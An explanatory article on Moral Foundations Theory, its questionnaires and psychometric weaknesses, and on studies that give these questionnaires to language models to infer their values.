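# Moral Foundations Theory and its critics: what a disputed instrument can show about the values of language models

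## The theory, its questionnaires and how a score is made

According to Moral Foundations Theory (MFT), a theory in social psychology, people tell right from wrong by several distinct intuitions, which evolution prepared and each culture develops in its own way. Its proponents call these intuitions foundations and began with a list of five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the cultural psychologist Craig Joseph published the first version in 2004, and Haidt, Jesse Graham and others have revised it since. Psychologists measure the foundations with questionnaires, mostly to compare cultures and political groups. More recently, researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots, and drawn conclusions about the models' values from the scores.

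### From three ethics to five foundations

*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) describes the theory's background as a dispute over whether morality is one thing or several. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern psychology of moral development, thought it was one thing, justice, and that children everywhere grow toward a better understanding of it. Carol Gilligan objected that care does not reduce to justice. Both were concerned with how individuals ought to treat other individuals.

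The anthropologist Richard Shweder found that people in India moralized much more than that. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) recount one of his cases, in which Brahmins considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. It is hard to see whom either act would harm or cheat. Shweder proposed that people around the world discuss morality in terms of one or more of three ethics: autonomy (harm, rights and justice), community (duty, respect and loyalty) and divinity (purity, sanctity and sin).

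Haidt wanted to join this anthropology to evolutionary psychology. Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, took five works on human universals, cultural differences and the social life of primates, listed the situations that people or chimpanzees react to as good or bad, and counted how many of the works mentioned each. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. Haidt and Joseph added purity as a fourth on the basis of research on disgust. They classed loyalty as one of the virtues of hierarchy, though a footnote named an "ingroup" module as the best candidate for a fifth. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When morality opposes justice*, treated ingroup loyalty as a separate foundation. The 2013 chapter nevertheless credits the 2004 essay with all five.

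Graham and colleagues base the theory on four claims and accept that it would have to be abandoned if any one of them were proved false. The first is that some moral knowledge is innate, meaning "organized in advance of experience" but not fixed. The second is that culture then revises this knowledge. The third is that quick, automatic feelings come first in moral judgment, and reasoning mostly follows to justify them. The fourth is that there are many foundations because our ancestors faced many recurring social problems. They compare the foundations to the tongue's five kinds of taste receptor, which are enough to support all the world's cuisines.

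| Foundation | Ancestral problem | Typical emotions | Something that triggers it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Compassion, anger at the perpetrator | Baby seals |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Anger, gratitude, guilt | A broken vending machine |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | Group pride, rage at traitors | Sports teams |
| Authority | Getting on within hierarchies | Respect, fear | Bosses |
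| Purity | Avoiding communicable disease | Disgust | Sexual behavior seen as deviant |

The last column matters for measurement. On this account, the care foundation evolved in response to the distress of one's own child, but nearly all questionnaire items about care are somewhat removed from that.

In 2009 Graham, Haidt and the psychologist Brian Nosek compared American liberals and conservatives on the foundations. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, trace the usual division of the five foundations into two groups back to that work. Care and fairness are called individualizing because they focus on the person who suffers or loses out, while loyalty, authority and purity are called binding because they focus on the group. The division is rough. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that a rule about treating one's own body as a temple belongs under purity but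 concerns no group. The division has lasted largely because it matches the one between liberals and conservatives in American politics.

### What it takes to be a foundation

A list that began as a count of mentions in five works invites the complaint that it is arbitrary. Graham and colleagues answered with five criteria, modeled on the ones that the psychologist Paul Ekman had drawn up for basic emotions:

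1. People condemn violations by third parties, even when the act does not affect them. Gossip is a good place to look, and people everywhere gossip about cheats.
2. The reaction is fast and emotional. A photograph or a one-sentence story is enough to set it off.
3. The concern appears in most cultures, though not necessarily in all. Hunter-gatherer societies carry extra weight here, and WEIRD societies are arguably the worst places to search.
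4. There is some sign of innate preparation, such as similar behavior in other primates or in infants whom nobody has yet taught.
5. An evolutionary model, preferably one that already exists, explains what advantage the trait gave. For fairness this is Robert Trivers's account of reciprocal altruism, in which animals return favors and punish cheats.

A candidate that meets all five must also differ from the foundations already on the list.

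The evidence for the original five foundations is uneven by this standard. Under the fourth criterion, the 2013 chapter gives no evidence for purity from either primates or infants. For authority, it gives evidence from primates but not from infants. Graham and colleagues think fairness meets every criterion extremely well, but they call the primate evidence for it anecdotal and disputed. Like Ekman, they treat the criteria as a matter of degree, so a gap in the evidence does not disqualify a foundation. They also expected the list to change, and named liberty, efficiency, ownership and honesty as candidates.

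None of the five criteria concerns questionnaires. Someone could accept every foundation on the list and still doubt that thirty survey questions measure them.

### Three instruments

The best-known instrument, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), has 30 scored items (questions or statements that respondents rate), six for each foundation. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) set out the form in two halves, and the statistical validation followed in 2011. In the "relevance" half, respondents rate how much a consideration bears on their judgments of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One care item reads "Whether or not someone was cruel". In the "judgment" half, they rate their agreement with a statement, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One purity item reads "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." Two further questions, one about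 whether someone was good at math, serve only to catch people who are not paying attention.

This format does not match the theory. MFT is about quick intuitions, while a relevance rating is a person's considered opinion of how they judge. Someone may rate loyalty as highly relevant and still not be bothered by a disloyal act. Graham, Haidt and Nosek acknowledged this in 2009, writing that such ratings are "best understood as self-theories about moral judgment" (quoted in Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015, *Moral foundations vignettes*).

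Clifford and colleagues therefore wrote short scenes of wrongdoing, the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Each is 14 to 17 words long and opens with "You see", and respondents rate how wrong the act is from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The fairness scenes include "You see a student copying a classmate's answer sheet on a makeup final exam", and the loyalty scenes include "You see a mayor saying that the neighboring town is a much better town." To check that each scene violated the intended foundation, the researchers had about 30 people rate it and pick the main reason it was wrong. They kept a scene only if at least 60% picked the intended foundation and fewer than 20% picked any one of the others. All the raters of the exam scene chose fairness, and 74% of those who read about the mayor chose loyalty. The final set of 132 scenes covers the original five foundations and liberty, and includes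 odd but harmless acts, such as drinking coffee with a spoon, for comparison.

The scenes differ in how bad they are. The exam scene averaged 3.4 for wrongness and the mayor scene 1.6. Across whole foundations, the averages ran from 2.0 for loyalty to 2.8 for purity. A respondent who gave every scene its average human rating would seem to care less about loyalty than about purity, but only because the loyalty scenes are milder. Raw vignette ratings mean little without a human baseline for the same scenes. The scenes also need adapting from place to place. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* replaced an American ambassador who jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans with a Polish ambassador in Germany.

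The third instrument, the MFQ-2, is a 36-item revision with six items for each of six foundations. Atari and colleagues started from 116 candidate statements and cut them to 50 over three rounds of surveys in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that they made the last cut with 3,902 people from 19 nations. They dropped the relevance format, which had lowered the consistency of the answers and which some researchers had been using on its own. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The team included many statements about emotional reactions to stay closer to the theory.

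### Why fairness became two foundations

The MFQ-2 replaces the fairness score with separate scores for equality, which covers intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which covers intuitions about reward according to merit or contribution. A candidate statement for equality was "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." One for proportionality was "I think people who are more hard-working should end up with more money." Many people would say both statements describe fairness but would agree with only one of them.

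Haidt, Graham and Sena Koleva, who co-wrote both papers, had rejected an equality foundation in 2013. They argued that equality is a special case of proportionality, because if everyone contributes the same, everyone should get the same. Critics replied that the theory could not account for concern about inequality itself. Other psychologists then found from people's answers that beliefs about equality and proportionality are distinct. The two are not opposite ends of one scale either, since a person can want merit rewarded and inequality reduced.

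The candidate items show what the old fairness score measured. Among Americans, Atari and colleagues found that agreement with the statement about equal incomes correlated at 0.34 with the MFQ fairness score (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one), while agreement with the statement about hard work correlated at 0.00. In India the figures were 0.11 and 0.12, so the old score was only weakly related to either statement there. The American result fits the wording of the MFQ, whose fairness items mention rights, equal treatment and inherited wealth but never reward for effort. The fairness scenes in the vignettes instead show cheating and free riding. Clifford and colleagues deliberately left out structural inequality because they feared that including it would measure political attitudes. A high fairness score on the MFQ therefore does not mean the same thing as a high fairness score on the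 vignettes, whether the respondent is a person or a machine.

### From six ratings to a profile

Care is a construct, an unobserved quality that a test is meant to measure. Researchers infer the care foundation from a person's answers. The six care items form a subscale, a part of the questionnaire that yields one score.

Suppose a respondent rates the three care items in the relevance half (emotional suffering, care for someone weak, cruelty) at 4, 3 and 5. In the judgment half, she gives 4 to the statement that compassion is the most crucial virtue and 5 to the one that condemns hurting a defenseless animal. She gives 1 to "It can never be right to kill a human being" because she accepts killing in self-defense. Her six ratings add up to 22, so her mean for the care subscale is 3.67. Some studies report the sum, from 0 to 30, and others the mean, from 0 to 5.

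Repeating this for the other foundations gives her moral profile. Her ratings are invented, but the comparison figures are the averages for politically moderate Americans that Graham, Haidt and Nosek print on the form.

| Foundation | Respondent, sum | Respondent, mean | Moderate Americans, sum | Moderate Americans, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 22 | 3.67 | 20.2 | 3.37 |
| Fairness | 21 | 3.50 | 20.5 | 3.42 |
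| Loyalty | 11 | 1.83 | 16.0 | 2.67 |
| Authority | 12 | 2.00 | 16.5 | 2.75 |
| Purity | 7 | 1.17 | 12.6 | 2.10 |

Her individualizing mean is 3.58 and her binding mean is 1.67, a gap of 1.92 points. The gap for the moderates is 0.89, so a researcher would probably describe her as leaning liberal.

Such a description loses a good deal of information. If she had been a pacifist and rated the item on killing 5, her care mean would have risen to 4.33, though she would be no more compassionate. Someone with quite different opinions, who gave ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, would get the same 3.67.

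Psychologists judge a subscale first by its reliability, meaning how consistently it measures whatever it measures. One common check is whether people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly. The usual coefficient is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form, for *k* items whose pairs correlate at *r* on average,

α = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*).

Researchers conventionally want an alpha of at least 0.70. In their first American and Indian sample, Atari and colleagues got 0.66 for care and 0.64 for fairness on the old MFQ, compared with 0.86 for purity. With six items, an alpha of 0.66 implies an average correlation of about 0.24 between two care items, which is modest. With the same correlation, four items would give an alpha of 0.56 and two items 0.39. This is why Haidt, on the website of his book *The Righteous Mind*, called two-item measures of the foundations extremely poor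 and said the shortest MFQ he and his colleagues would endorse has 20 items, four per foundation. For the MFQ-2, PsyPost reports values of omega, a related coefficient, between 0.73 and 0.95 across nations.

Validity is harder to achieve than reliability, because the subscale has to measure the construct it is named for. Six paraphrases of one sentence would be highly reliable but would measure little beyond people's reaction to that sentence. The evidence for validity comes mostly from correlations with other measures. For instance, people with high MFQ care scores also score high on empathy, and people with high purity scores are more easily disgusted and attend religious services more often.

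### The same item as a prompt

To test a language model, a researcher puts the item in a prompt, the text the model receives. The prompt might contain the question from the relevance half, the scale from 0 to 5, the words "Whether or not someone was cruel" and a request to reply with one digit. The model assigns a probability to each continuation, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a 5 on one run and a 4 on the next. Researchers therefore run the prompt many times and average the answers.

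If 50 runs produce 38 fives, 10 fours and 2 replies saying that an AI has no personal moral views, the mean over the 48 usable replies is 4.79. If the researcher counts the two refusals as zeros, the mean is 4.60. Repeating the procedure for the other five care items gives a care score, and repeating it for all 30 items gives a profile that looks just like the one in the table above.

The 50 runs show how one model's answers vary on one wording, so they cannot be treated as answers from 50 respondents. More runs would give a more precise average for that wording, but would not show how the model would answer a different one. Cronbach's alpha does not carry over either, because it depends on differences between people, and the model is a single respondent. A model that gave 5 to every item on every run would be perfectly repeatable, but its answers would reveal nothing about its values.

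### From the digits to a claim about values

Suppose that the model's profile resembles the invented respondent's, and that a researcher concludes that the model has liberal values and will act on them. That conclusion rests on a chain of inference with five links:

1. The items measure separate foundations. If they do not, the five scores are several names for fewer things. Already Zakharin and Bates report that models with five factors fit people's answers poorly.
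2. Scores can be compared between groups. A 3.67 has to mean the same from an American, an Iranian and a machine, or the comparison with moderate Americans is empty.
3. The scores carry the political or moral meaning that researchers give them. A low binding score has to indicate something about moral outlook, and not merely about religion or party.
4. A model answers as a person does. The authors of the items assumed respondents who have feelings and some knowledge of themselves, and who report on both.
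5. The model's score predicts what it does when someone asks it for advice or gives it a task.

Researchers can test the first three on people alone, and have done so for years. The last two require evidence from models. If an early one fails, a later one may still hold, since a score might predict a model's behavior quite well even if nobody knew what it measured. The score would then be useful for forecasting but would not show that the model has a care or purity foundation.

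## What studies have concluded about language models

Researchers who give moral foundations questionnaires to language models have reached five main conclusions:

1. Each model has a stable moral profile.
2. Most models lean liberal.
3. Models from different developers have different profiles.
4. More capable models are further from the average human.
5. Models reflect Western morality in every language.

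The evidence comes from different models and different instruments, and the earliest studies found models that looked conservative.

### Early models that looked conservative

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave the 30-item MFQ to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. They asked each model every question 50 times and kept the most common answer. They then compared the model's five foundation scores with the averages of nine human groups, made up of liberals, moderates and conservatives from each of three samples: anonymous internet users, American students and Korean students. They measured the distance between a model and a group by adding up the five absolute differences.

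Four of the five models were nearest to a conservative group. The GPT-3 version DaVinci2 was 1.23 points from the anonymous conservatives, 1.48 from the moderates and 4.03 from the liberals. Some other results were nearly tied. PaLM was 0.90 points from Korean conservatives and 0.93 from Korean moderates, and among the American students it was nearest to the moderates. The fifth model, DaVinci3, is another GPT-3 version, which OpenAI is thought to have trained further on human feedback. It was nearest to Korean moderates, with Korean liberals only 0.02 points further away. Abdulhai and colleagues suggested that the training text had a slight conservative bias, which the human feedback had possibly corrected.

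They also had DaVinci2 decide how much to give to the charity Save the Children. It gave $88 on average after a prompt chosen to raise its care score and $145 after one chosen to raise its loyalty score. They took this as evidence that the scores are related to behavior. But the loyalty prompt was "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", which encourages generosity regardless of its effect on the loyalty score.

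Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, got a similar political result from relatives of BERT, an older type of language model. They left out the GPT models, partly because those models' answers vary from run to run. They paired each MFQ item with each possible response and used the model's probability that the response followed from the item. The models generally scored higher on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do.

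### Twenty-one models and 116 vignettes

The conclusions about liberal lean, developers and capability all appear in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025). Kirgis gave 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The oldest was GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the newer ones included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Each model rated each scene separately on the vignettes' usual scale from 0 to 4.

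Kirgis then subtracted the average human rating of each scene, taken from Clifford and colleagues, from the model's rating and averaged the differences for each foundation. If people rate a loyalty scene 1.6 on average and a model rates it 1.2, the difference is −0.4. The subtraction adjusts for how mild or serious each scene is. The comparison depends on one American sample, which Kirgis names as a weakness.

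The models ranked the foundations roughly as people did. On average, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less serious. The largest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings. Most models rated odd but harmless acts at about 0, and only Meta's and xAI's models rated them at least as severely as people did.

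The scores for seven of the models may be too low. For 14 models, Kirgis averaged ten answers per scene. For xAI's two models and the five OpenAI models that do not reason at length before answering, Kirgis used the probabilities of the three likeliest tokens (a token is a word or part of one, here a digit), multiplied each rating by its probability and added the results. The printed formula does not rescale the three probabilities to add up to 1. If a model gives a probability of 0.60 to a rating of 3, 0.25 to a 2 and 0.10 to a 4, the formula gives 2.70, while the weighted average of those three ratings is 2.70/0.95, or 2.84.

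If the analysis followed the formula as printed, the scores of those seven models are too low. The error would be tiny where a model is nearly certain of its answer. Because the error lowers scores, it cannot explain why models rated care violations above the human average, but it could have made OpenAI's low loyalty ratings look lower than they were. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) avoided the problem by rescaling over all six possible MFQ ratings.

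#### Which foundations go together

Kirgis also checked whether the foundations fall into the two groups that the theory expects. The study used Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings of the models agree, for each pair of foundations. Loyalty, authority and purity correlated strongly with one another, as the theory predicts for the binding foundations. Care and fairness, which make up the individualizing group, did not correlate strongly with each other, but care did correlate strongly with purity and authority.

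Kirgis regards the pattern as some support for using MFT on models, and suggests that care is the exception because all developers try to prevent toxic output. That explanation is plausible but untested. The exception is serious because the usual liberal profile combines high care with high fairness. Scores for the two on the MFQ correlate at 0.61 among the 1,282 Norwegians used for comparison in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026). Even the pattern's strong correlations are uncertain, because the models are few and several are versions of one another. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead looks for the foundations in models' internal activity.

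#### Distance from the human average

The last main analysis is a principal component analysis, a way of drawing many measurements on a flat chart. Each model has a long list of ratings, one per scene. The method finds the direction in which the lists differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most among those that remain. If *X* is the table of ratings, with one row per model and each column centered on its average, the method factors it as

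*X* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ.

The first two columns of *XV* give the models' positions on the chart, and the first two columns of *V* show how much each scene contributes to each axis. Kirgis averaged these contributions by foundation and found that loyalty accounted for most of the horizontal axis. On the vertical axis, purity contributed in the opposite direction from fairness and liberty.

Models from the same developer tended to lie close together, most clearly OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5-Turbo. The human average was closer to the models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, and to older and smaller models generally, than to recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average, with lower ratings for loyalty and authority and higher ones for care, fairness and liberty. Kirgis calls this perhaps the study's most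 significant finding.

The finding about capability is weaker than the finding about liberal lean. Kirgis reports no separate measure of capability, and newer models differ from older ones in training as well as ability. Kirgis acknowledges that the study was not designed to separate these causes. The description of the data is also inconsistent. The appendix gives a table of 16 responses to 100 questions, instead of 21 models and 116 scenes, and a later formula has 129 rows.

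The older GPT-3 results do not show a steady drift either. The two smallest versions were further from most of the human groups than DaVinci2 was. Abdulhai and colleagues write that DaVinci3 moved away from human populations, but in the distances they report, it is nearer than DaVinci2 to five of the nine groups, further from three and equally far from one.

### Liberal lean and developers in newer models

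In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), Shao, Tao and colleagues gave nine models the MFQ and six other questionnaires in Chinese and English in April 2026. The models were GPT-5.4 and its mini version, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2. Most scored higher on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity. Politically moderate Americans have the same ordering, and the study has no human comparison for the MFQ, so this result alone does not show a liberal lean.

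Andersen and Dichas compare language models with human averages, though they test only small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the Norwegian MFQ, which scores each foundation from 6 to 36, Google's Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on care against a human average of 26.7, and 33.3 on fairness against 27.0. Its scores on the binding foundations were close to the human ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B exceeded the human averages on care and fairness by less, but it scored 26.7 on purity against a human average of 20.0, which does not fit a liberal profile.

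A model's developer only partly predicts how it answers. Shao and colleagues found that, across all seven questionnaires, the two Claude models gave almost identical answers and the two GPT models gave fairly similar ones, while the two Gemini models clearly differed. Some models answered more like a rival developer's model than like one from their own region.

### What researchers mean by a stable profile

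Stability can mean that a model gives the same answer when asked again. Shao and colleagues ran every questionnaire five times in each language and trained a program to recognize each of the nine models from its answers. The program identified the correct model in up to 84% of cases, compared with 11% for guessing. It used all seven questionnaires and which questions the models failed to answer, so the result is weak evidence about the MFQ alone.

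Abdulhai and colleagues also tested whether a model's profile is stable across contexts by placing 50 unrelated dialogues from books before the questionnaire, one at a time. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores hardly changed, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores were steadier than DaVinci2's.

To separate the effects of repetition and context, Costa and colleagues had 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, answer each MFQ question ten times in the role of each of 100 characters. When the same character answered the same question again, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings typically varied by about 0.01 points on the scale from 0 to 5, while those of the least consistent models, including DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4, varied by about 0.3. Nearly all of this difference between models was associated with their developer. When the character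 changed, every model's ratings varied by at least 0.66 points. The researchers used a low temperature, a setting that reduces randomness. In the OpenAI models they checked, repeated answers varied more at higher temperatures.

When Shao and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, MFQ scores changed more than scores on any other questionnaire. They collected answers to the reworded version in June, so updates to the models may have contributed. The models also gave no valid answer to 15% of MFQ items, even after up to five attempts, including 27% of the loyalty items and 22% of the purity items. The researchers averaged the remaining answers, so some loyalty scores are based on fewer than six items, and not always the same ones.

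Andersen and Dichas reversed only the order of the answer scale, so that 1 stood for the strongest agreement or relevance, and then converted the answers back to the original order. The squared distance from the Norwegian average, adjusted for how much people vary on each foundation, fell from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B.

Three of the six models, two Norwegian ones and the smallest Qwen, failed the MFQ's two attention-check items with the scale in its normal order. Some models had looked close to human on average only because they gave flat or middling answers to everything. Qwen3-8B had a 99% chance of passing the checks in the normal order but a 30% chance when the scale was reversed.

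Kirgis also cites a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues, who found that models' answers to the abstract MFQ were inconsistent with their answers to the concrete vignettes.

### Western morality in every language

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral NeMo, 100 times in each of eight languages. Aksoy told the models not to use words such as "cannot" and "unable", so that they would choose from the answer options. Aksoy counted English, French, Spanish and Russian as WEIRD languages and Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese as non-WEIRD. The table shows the average score in the WEIRD languages minus the average in the non-WEIRD languages. Scores range from 1 to 5.

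| Foundation | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Mistral NeMo | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.37 | +0.63 | +0.84 | +0.45 |
| Equality | −0.48 | −0.08 | +0.26 | +0.24 |
| Proportionality | +0.04 | +0.92 | +0.60 | +0.45 |
| Loyalty | +0.07 | +0.57 | +0.47 | +0.69 |
| Authority | −0.22 | +0.34 | +0.27 | +0.68 |
| Purity | +0.26 | +0.32 | +0.24 | +0.19 |

Aksoy concluded that the models do not impose English moral norms on other languages, contrary to the usual claim, but that they may carry cultural biases. Neither conclusion is secure. English differed little from most of the other languages, with Spanish the main exception, as one would expect if English norms did carry over. Of the 24 differences in the table, 21 are positive, so the models mostly gave higher ratings to everything in the first group of languages. A simpler explanation is a tendency to use the upper end of the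 scale, which would produce this pattern without any difference in values.

Aksoy also compared the models with people, using 100 human responses for each of six languages. The two GPT models differed significantly from people on four of the six foundations, Llama 3.1 on five and Mistral NeMo on all six. These differences do not by themselves show that the models lean Western.

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) varied the country instead of the language. Six open-weight models, one small and one large from each of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, answered the MFQ-2 50 times as if from each of 19 countries. Münker concluded that models flatten moral differences between cultures and represent Western views better than others.

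Münker's description of the questionnaire mistakenly lists fairness and liberty among the six scales, where the MFQ-2 has equality and proportionality. The appendix prints the correct items, and the item numbers in its scoring key are right, so the mistake seems not to have affected the scores. The distances between models and people are harder to explain. Münker calls them mean absolute differences, but some exceed 4, the largest possible difference between two ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. They may be sums over the six foundations.

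Even taken as a relative measure, the distances do not support the conclusion about Western views. Averaged over the six models, the distance is 1.42 for the five African countries and 1.57 for the five European ones. Japan does stand out, at 2.97. The evidence for flattening is also mixed. Mistral 7B gave statistically indistinguishable answers for different countries on 34 of the 36 items, but both Qwen models and the larger Mistral distinguished between countries on at least 32. Size had no consistent effect. The larger Mistral was much closer to people than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen was further away than its smaller version.

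*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a Western lean. It compared ten American and ten Chinese models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 515 American and 517 Chinese people on the MFQ-2. The researchers first standardized each respondent's ratings to remove any general habit of rating high or low. All 20 models answered more like the Americans, and a model's country of origin made no detectable difference on this questionnaire. Similarity averaged about 0.21 on a measure where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 an unrelated one. It rose by only 0.017 when the questions were in the language of the people the models were being compared with. The models also resembled Americans more on 19 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes.

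On the MFQ-2, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Part of the models' apparent American lean may therefore come from the measure or the samples, although Haslett and colleagues found a substantially larger gap for every model. Because the study compared only two nationalities, it can show that the models resemble Americans more than Chinese people, but not that they have a Western outlook in every language.

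Studies disagree about how the language of the questionnaire affects models' scores. Shao and colleagues found that their nine newer models tended to score higher on purity, loyalty and authority in Chinese than in English, and lower on fairness. Aksoy's older models had scored lower on purity and loyalty in the non-WEIRD languages, a group that included Chinese. The two studies used different models and different versions of the questionnaire, and either difference could explain the reversal.

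## Whether the items measure five separate things

A profile of five scores makes sense only if the six care items share something that the loyalty items lack. Psychologists test this with confirmatory factor analysis. They propose a set of factors, work out how strongly the answers to each pair of items should correlate if those factors are right, and compare these predictions with the correlations in people's answers. On the MFQ, models with five factors have usually matched the answers better than models with one or two, but not well enough to meet the field's usual standards.

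### How the test works

The analysis treats each answer as partly the product of a factor and partly error:

answer to item *i* = λᵢ × factor + errorᵢ

The loading, λ, is a number that expresses how strongly the item depends on the factor. Researchers put all the answers on a standard scale first, so that most loadings lie between 0 and 1. The test then has four steps:

1. The researcher assigns each item to one factor and sets its loadings on the other factors to zero.
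2. These assignments imply a correlation for every pair of items. If two care items have loadings of 0.6 and 0.5, they should correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the second item belongs to fairness instead, and the care and fairness factors correlate at 0.6, the two items should correlate at only 0.18.
3. Software searches for the loadings and factor correlations that bring the implied correlations as close as possible to the observed ones. Thirty items form 435 pairs, and a five-factor model has just 40 numbers to adjust (30 loadings and 10 correlations between factors).
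4. The software sums up the remaining discrepancies in a statistic called χ². For a correct model, χ² should be about equal to the degrees of freedom, here 435 − 40 = 395.

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the proposed model *M* does than a baseline model *B*, in which no item correlates with any other:

CFI = 1 − (χ²_M − df_M) / (χ²_B − df_B)

A CFI of 1 is the best possible, and the usual threshold is 0.95, though some researchers accept 0.90. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for the number of respondents, so lower is better. The usual limit is 0.06, and values up to 0.08 count as fair.

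Zakharin and Bates tested a five-factor model on 2,039 British respondents and got a χ² of 4,752, which exceeds the degrees of freedom by 4,357. The excess for the baseline model works out to about 15,800. The CFI is therefore 1 − 4,357/15,800, or 0.724, which indicates poor fit, though the RMSEA of 0.074 indicates fair fit.

The two indices disagree because MFQ items correlate only weakly, so a model that assumes no correlations is not far wrong and is hard to improve on by much. In this sample, the five-factor model would have needed an RMSEA of about 0.03, half the usual limit, to reach a CFI of 0.95. Some of the MFQ's bad reputation therefore comes from weakly correlated items, and does not show that five is the wrong number of foundations.

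### Five factors fit best, and still poorly

In 2011 Graham, Nosek and colleagues validated the MFQ on 34,476 people, mostly from Western countries, who had answered it online. They compared models with one to six factors, and the one with five correlated factors fitted best. Its RMSEA was 0.046, but its CFI was only 0.824.

Zakharin and Bates (2024) listed the results of this and later studies in *Correction*. They had given wrong figures for one of the studies in 2021. The table shows a selection of the results.

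| Sample | People | Best-fitting model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American volunteers online, 2011 | 26,014 | Five factors | 0.824 | 0.048 |
| South Korean students, 2012 | 478 | Five factors | 0.681 | 0.068 |
| New Zealand, national sample, 2014 | 3,994 | Five factors | 0.829 | 0.063 |
| Swedish students, 2015 | 540 | Five factors | 0.679 | 0.072 |
| Finland, national sample, 2017 | 874 | Five factors | 0.749 | 0.078 |
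| Turkey, three samples, 2019 | 1,432 | Five factors | 0.850 | 0.104 |
| UK, online, 2019 | 1,042 | Five factors and two for question format | 0.910 | 0.050 |
| UK, online, 2021 | 322 | Three factors | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Western countries, relevance items only, 2019 | 4,971 | Five factors | 0.940 | 0.050 |
| Non-Western countries, relevance items only, 2019 | 1,997 | Five factors | 0.940 | 0.060 |

The last two rows come from *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (Doğruyol et al., 2019). They are the best evidence for five factors on the MFQ, but the test was easier to pass because 15 items form only 105 pairs and all 15 share one question and one answer scale.

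Shortening the questionnaire does not help by itself. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave a Dutch version of the 20-item MFQ to 1,496 students in Ghent. A five-factor model had no stable solution because the fairness and purity factors correlated too highly. This is odd, since the theory classes fairness as an individualizing foundation and purity as a binding one. A three-factor model had a CFI of 0.72.

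The same students also filled in the Sacredness Scale, on which they stated how much money they would want for acts such as kicking a dog in the head. A five-factor model reached a CFI of 0.94, but a single-factor model already reached 0.90. A model can fit the answers well even if its factors are not very distinct, so one also has to look at how strongly the factors correlate.

### Question format and the habit of agreeing

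The MFQ's split into relevance and judgment items distorts its factor structure, whatever the foundations are like. Suppose that people differ in how readily they call anything relevant, and that each relevance item loads at 0.4 on this tendency. Any two relevance items will then correlate by an extra 0.16, even if one is about cruelty and the other about disloyalty. The correlation between a relevance item and a judgment item will not increase in this way, even if both are about care. A model with only five factors cannot reproduce this pattern.

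The MFQ also has no reverse-scored items, on which agreement would lower the score. Someone who tends to agree with any statement therefore gets high scores on all five foundations. If every item has a loading of 0.3 on this tendency, all 435 correlations between items rise by 0.09, and the foundations look more alike than they are.

The results in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire* (Harper and Rhodes, 2021) show the effect of format. Harper and Rhodes gave 428 British respondents the MFQ and nine items on liberty, and let the software group the items freely. Six relevance items about care and fairness formed a factor that Harper and Rhodes named compassion. Three judgment items, two about care and one about fairness, formed another. The software had grouped these care and fairness items by question format rather than by foundation.

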